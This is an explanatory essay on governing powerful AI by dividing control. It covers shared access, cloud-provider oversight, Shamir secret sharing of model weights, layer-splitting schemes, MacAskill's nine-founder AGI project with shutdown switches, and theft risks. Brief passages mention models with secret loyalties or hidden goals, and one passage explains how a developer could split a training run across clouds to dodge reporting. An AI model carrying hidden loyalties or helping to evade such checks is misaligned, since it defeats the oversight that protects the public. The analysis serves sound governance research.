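Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, such as auditors, safety institutes and legislators from all the main parties. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one company's systems with secret loyalties could not overpower the rest. The suppliers would also have to use different laboratories' models to design their products, because a single corrupted model could otherwise introduce the same flaw into all of them, which is the common-mode error that Sagan described at nuclear sites.

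Sharing access is almost the opposite of splitting a capability. Each group with access can do everything the model allows, so the groups can watch and resist one another, but any of them could also misuse it. If the capability is split, no group can act alone, but one that secretly assembled the parts would have a capability no other group could match. Davidson and colleagues mostly recommend sharing, with access to military skills limited to a much smaller circle.

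They admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but reply that some, such as the terms of a contract between a government and a laboratory, cannot change unless both sides agree, and that many would-be plotters act only when they see an easy chance. The first point is less convincing, because the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's terms by changing suppliers.

### Cloud companies as a check

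A laboratory that rents its computers depends on an outside cloud company, which could notice misuse and stop it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the law give cloud companies four duties: protecting models from theft, keeping records on the largest customers, verifying what those customers do, and cutting off any that break the rules. Banks already have similar duties to identify customers and block illegal payments.

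Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information in order to send bills and manage their machines. These records can probably show whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the work has used. They do not show what data the customer is using or whether the customer has run a required safety test. A cloud company could therefore report that a very large training run had begun, but not that the model was being trained to obey one person. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing their code.

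The United States began to require some of this record-keeping for foreign customers under an executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Ansari notes.

The check is weakest when the cloud and the laboratory have the same owner. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal computing, so that it could not escape them by claiming to have no customers, though they accept that such close ties create "complex challenges". A legal duty to keep records could still work if outsiders audited the records. The cloud business is much less likely to refuse service, because the manager who cut off the laboratory would answer to the executive who wanted the work done. Investment creates a milder conflict. Amazon, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of it, so refusing service would reduce both Amazon's sales and the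 value of its stake.

Using an independent cloud company as a check has its own drawback, because storing the laboratory's weights on the company's machines gives thieves another organisation to attack.

### Splitting a secret

A laboratory could also encrypt its weights and divide the key among several holders. Secret sharing, a threshold method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets any *k* of *n* holders rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

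Suppose three people are to share the secret number 5 so that any two of them can recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line 5 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0, and each holder gets the line's value at a different nonzero *x*.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
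|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 3 |

Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret together. From *x* = 1 to *x* = 3 the value goes from 8 to 3, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. Since *x* rises by 2, the slope is 3, and subtracting 3 from 8 gives the secret, 5. Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 8 at *x* = 1. Every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits some line through that point, so holder 1 cannot rule any of them out.

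Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits, and higher thresholds use curves instead of straight lines. Whoever sets up the scheme knows the whole key and has to destroy their copy afterwards, unless a machine generates the shares without showing anyone the key.

### The machine that runs the model

Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but once enough holders combine their shares to run the model, the computer running it has the weights in usable form. Whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. This problem is more serious for a model than for a bomb, because a bomb is destroyed when it is used, while someone who unlocks a model once can keep it.

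One answer is secure hardware: chips that decrypt the weights only inside a protected area and only for an approved program. The holders could send their shares directly to such a chip after checking which program it was running. They would have to trust the chip's designer and hope that the building's owner could not break into the chip. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, since no chip can resist every attack. Seals work for uranium partly because a state needs weeks or months to turn stolen material into weapon parts. Copying a model might take only hours, so evidence of tampering could come too late.

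Joint computation lets the holders use the weights without unlocking them. Suppose the 5 in the example is one of a model's weights, and the model has to multiply it by an input of 4. Holders 1 and 3 each multiply their own share by 4, which gives 10 and 1 modulo 11. The line through those new values meets *x* = 0 at 9, which is the right answer because 5 × 4 = 20, and 20 is 9 modulo 11. Neither holder learns the weight while computing this.

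Other steps in a model are harder because the holders must exchange messages during the calculation, and a large model performs a great many of these steps. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider the overhead of cryptographic methods too high for use at scale. They work for Pluralis Research, which is developing an alternative, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

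Their alternative gives each participant a few consecutive layers of the model. Data passes from one participant to the next, and nobody ever has all the layers. A cheat could still leave, rejoin under other names and collect the layers one at a time, so the system keeps changing them in ways that cancel out. In a simple model, one participant might multiply by 6 and the next by 2, for a product of 12. If the system multiplies the first weight by a random number, say 5, and divides the second by the same number, the weights become 30 and 0.4 and the product is still 12. Someone who combines the new 30 with the old 2 gets 60 instead of 12. The real system does this with large matrices.

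When Long and colleagues changed the weights every 30 seconds, running a model with a billion parameters took about 3 per cent longer and used about 10 per cent more memory. Changing the weights less often during training added 1.6 per cent to the training time. They also simulated a theft by combining layers from different moments and retraining the result. Matching a model trained from scratch took at least 60 per cent of the computing used in the original training. That would stop a hobbyist, but a rival state could still save up to 40 per cent of the computing by stealing the layers.

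The protection also depends heavily on the share of machines an attacker controls. Suppose a model has eight stages with four copies of each, and the attacker has 1 per cent of a large pool of machines. By Long and colleagues' formula, the chance of collecting a matching set is about 4 per cent over a million changes, which take nearly a year. With 3 per cent of the machines, the chance at each change is 6,561 times higher, and the attacker could expect to succeed within days. So far the company has tested the method only in simulations on single machines, with models far smaller than the leading ones.

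This method suits thousands of strangers better than a few governments. States cannot rejoin under false names, but each would have a large share of the machines. If every state held different layers, any one of them could stop the model by switching off its machines. Duplicating layers across states for reliability would allow a smaller group of them to assemble a complete copy.

### Nine founding states

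In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill applies secret sharing to a whole AI programme. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He published the note as unfinished work and expects many of its details to be wrong.

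His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ calculations.

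| Part of the project | Rule | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 52 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for the other founders together | Makes the project acceptable to Washington |
| Major decisions | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Limits American power over releases and the model's basic rules |
| Weights | Encrypted, with parts held by every founder and six of the nine needed to unlock them | Stops one state from taking the model |
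| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Leaves the partners with computing of their own |
| Shutdown switches | Available to the leaders of all nine | Guards against a state that seizes the data centres |

Governments, companies and individuals could buy another 23 per cent of the shares, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the rules. China could join, but not as a founder. MacAskill also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, although most of the best chips come from there, to make Chinese membership more likely.

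The draft treaty at the end of the note requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision, without the separate majority of founders. Companies and individuals would have no votes, so if they bought all of the 23 per cent on sale, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes. The United States, with 52 per cent of the shares, would then hold 67.5 per cent of the votes and could take every major decision alone. The requirement for six founders to agree is therefore essential, but a negotiator could easily mistake it for a detail and trade it away.

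### If the United States defected

Suppose the project succeeds, and an American president sends troops to the data centres on American soil and orders the contractor to work for the United States alone.

If the weights there are still encrypted, the president needs consent from five of the other eight founders, so four refusals would block this. If each founder refuses independently with probability 0.3, as in the earlier examples, the chance of at least four refusals is only 19 per cent. If the probability is 0.6, that chance rises to 83 per cent. The arrangement therefore depends on how willing these states are to defy Washington, and nearly all of them are American military allies.

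If the model is already running in those data centres, its weights are unlocked in the machines there. This is the more likely case, because the president can choose when to act. The partners would then have to shut the machines down before American engineers disconnected the switches.

A chip that stops unless it regularly receives a new licence is safer than one that waits for a stop signal, which somebody could block by cutting the cable. Ansari describes a proposal to put about 10,000 licence-checking circuits on each chip, together taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough chips.

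Switches also create a risk of mistaken shutdowns. If any founder could use one alone, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown that year would be 37 per cent.

Even without the weights, the United States would keep its half of the computers and the contractor's staff, who know how to train the model. If the original training took four months on all the project's machines, repeating it on half of them would take eight. The partners could refuse to sell new chipmaking equipment, but the existing chips would keep working for years.

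Six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without American consent and run the model in their own half of the data centres. The note does not discuss this, but it may be the partners' best protection, because it would let them respond to a seizure, as the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among nations intended. The United States might reject the six-of-nine rule for the same reason.

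MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept even the switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, describes Finnveden's alternative, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. This would work if the partners' chips were in American data centres and the partners could destroy them from abroad. If each state kept its chips at home, the partners could destroy only their own computing power, which would leave the Americans further ahead.

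By joining, the United States would share the costs and gain foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill thinks it would be willing to bear much larger costs if its leaders believed that AI was about to improve explosively, but that they probably will not believe this, which would make cost-sharing a more important reason to join. He has become more hesitant about the idea because he now gives more weight to the possibility that the acceleration will be milder and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Davidson and colleagues advise against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because no rival would be advanced enough to check its systems for secret loyalties.

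### Other international designs

MacAskill's project would have fewer checks without the split weights. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international developer and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. Such a monopoly would make control of the one permitted institution extremely valuable.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, takes the opposite approach and proposes that middle-sized powers build leading models together without the United States or China. According to figures it cites for October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries together 79,000. The partners would pool their computing, data and researchers at a few main sites,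 and try new methods instead of matching American spending.

The blueprint does not propose splitting the model weights, and it recommends quick decisions over long searches for consensus. If it worked, another organisation would have the full capability, which would make exclusive access by one country less likely. But it would not stop the new partnership's own leaders from misusing the model. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the project would in practice rely on American-made chips, so Washington could slow it by withholding them.

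The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an "open global investment" model in 2025. Companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. This model is the closest to what already exists and would probably be the easiest to set up. Shareholders could receive profits and vote for directors, but they would not hold part of the weights or a shutdown switch. A government that seized a company's data centres could ignore its shareholders.

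| Design | Who could use the full model | What could stop its most powerful member |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Any six of nine founders, or whoever seizes a running copy | Key shares, switches and the partners' data centres |
| Oxford blueprint | The partnership | Rival projects in the United States and China, and American control of chips |
| Open global investment | The companies, under regulation | Courts, regulators and other investors |

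### How long a split stays useful

All these designs assume that a leading model is hard to obtain elsewhere, and theft is the most direct threat to that assumption. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that preventing determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Splitting the key leaves fewer places where a thief could find the whole model, but it does not protect running copies.

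Falling training costs are a slower threat. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and better methods and chips cut the cost of matching it by two-thirds every year. After three years, anyone with about $37 million could train its equal without the key holders' permission. Even if the key holders' newest model were still ahead, that lead would help against a coup, where a plotter needs an advantage over everyone else, but not against someone who only needs a model good enough to help make a biological weapon.

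Open-weight models have the same effect immediately, because anyone can use published weights without permission. Abecassis and colleagues write that some open models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on certain skills in 2025, though they put the overall gap at more than six months. Open models reduce the danger of exclusive access but increase the danger of ordinary misuse. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to block the release of weights for models with dangerous capabilities, which would make the split useful again. Any such ban would need the cooperation of every country able to train such a model.

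### Training over many sites

Rules for data centres work best if a large model has to be trained in one large building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two alternatives. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many volunteers or small firms contribute computers over the internet with nobody in charge.

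Dividing computing power and model weights among several holders became easier when researchers found ways for the computers to exchange results less often, in some cases cutting the traffic by a factor of 500. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a decentralised model with 10 billion parameters, synchronised once every 38 minutes.

A developer could use these methods to avoid detection. If the law required reports on training runs above 10²⁵ calculations, a developer could split a run just over the limit evenly among eleven cloud companies, and each would see less than a tenth of the limit. The companies would have to compare records to detect the whole run. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could also disguise the traffic between sites.

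Decentralised training runs were still small in 2025. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² calculations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. This is about one 170th of the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold and one 17,000th of MacAskill's limit. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt the same methods and have far more chips, so they think export controls on chips will remain useful.

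If decentralised systems do grow, they may be impossible to switch off, since they would not depend on any one company or building. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the Pluralis method would also keep safety researchers from inspecting the weights and officials from disabling them. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together, but those participants would earn money from its use.

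### Safety work and security

Dividing control could also delay work that makes AI safer. Researchers who look for hidden goals in a model need its weights, and often need to change them and test again. If every experiment required six governments' consent, this work might take months longer. To limit the delay, the founders could approve a programme of tests in advance and let researchers work on supervised machines. MacAskill also argues that a project with no close rival could pause for a few months at a dangerous point, which might give safety researchers more time than they lost waiting for consent.

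Adding holders can make a model harder to steal if each has only a share of the key, but easier to steal if each has a copy of the model. Suppose a spy has a 10 per cent chance of stealing any one founder's share of the key, and the thefts are independent. The chance of getting six of the nine shares is about 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 10 if a single state held the whole key. But if the model runs in five countries and each site has a 10 per cent chance of losing a copy, the chance of losing at least one is 41 per cent. The project could reduce that risk by running the model at only one or two sites, but the host states would then be best placed to seize it.
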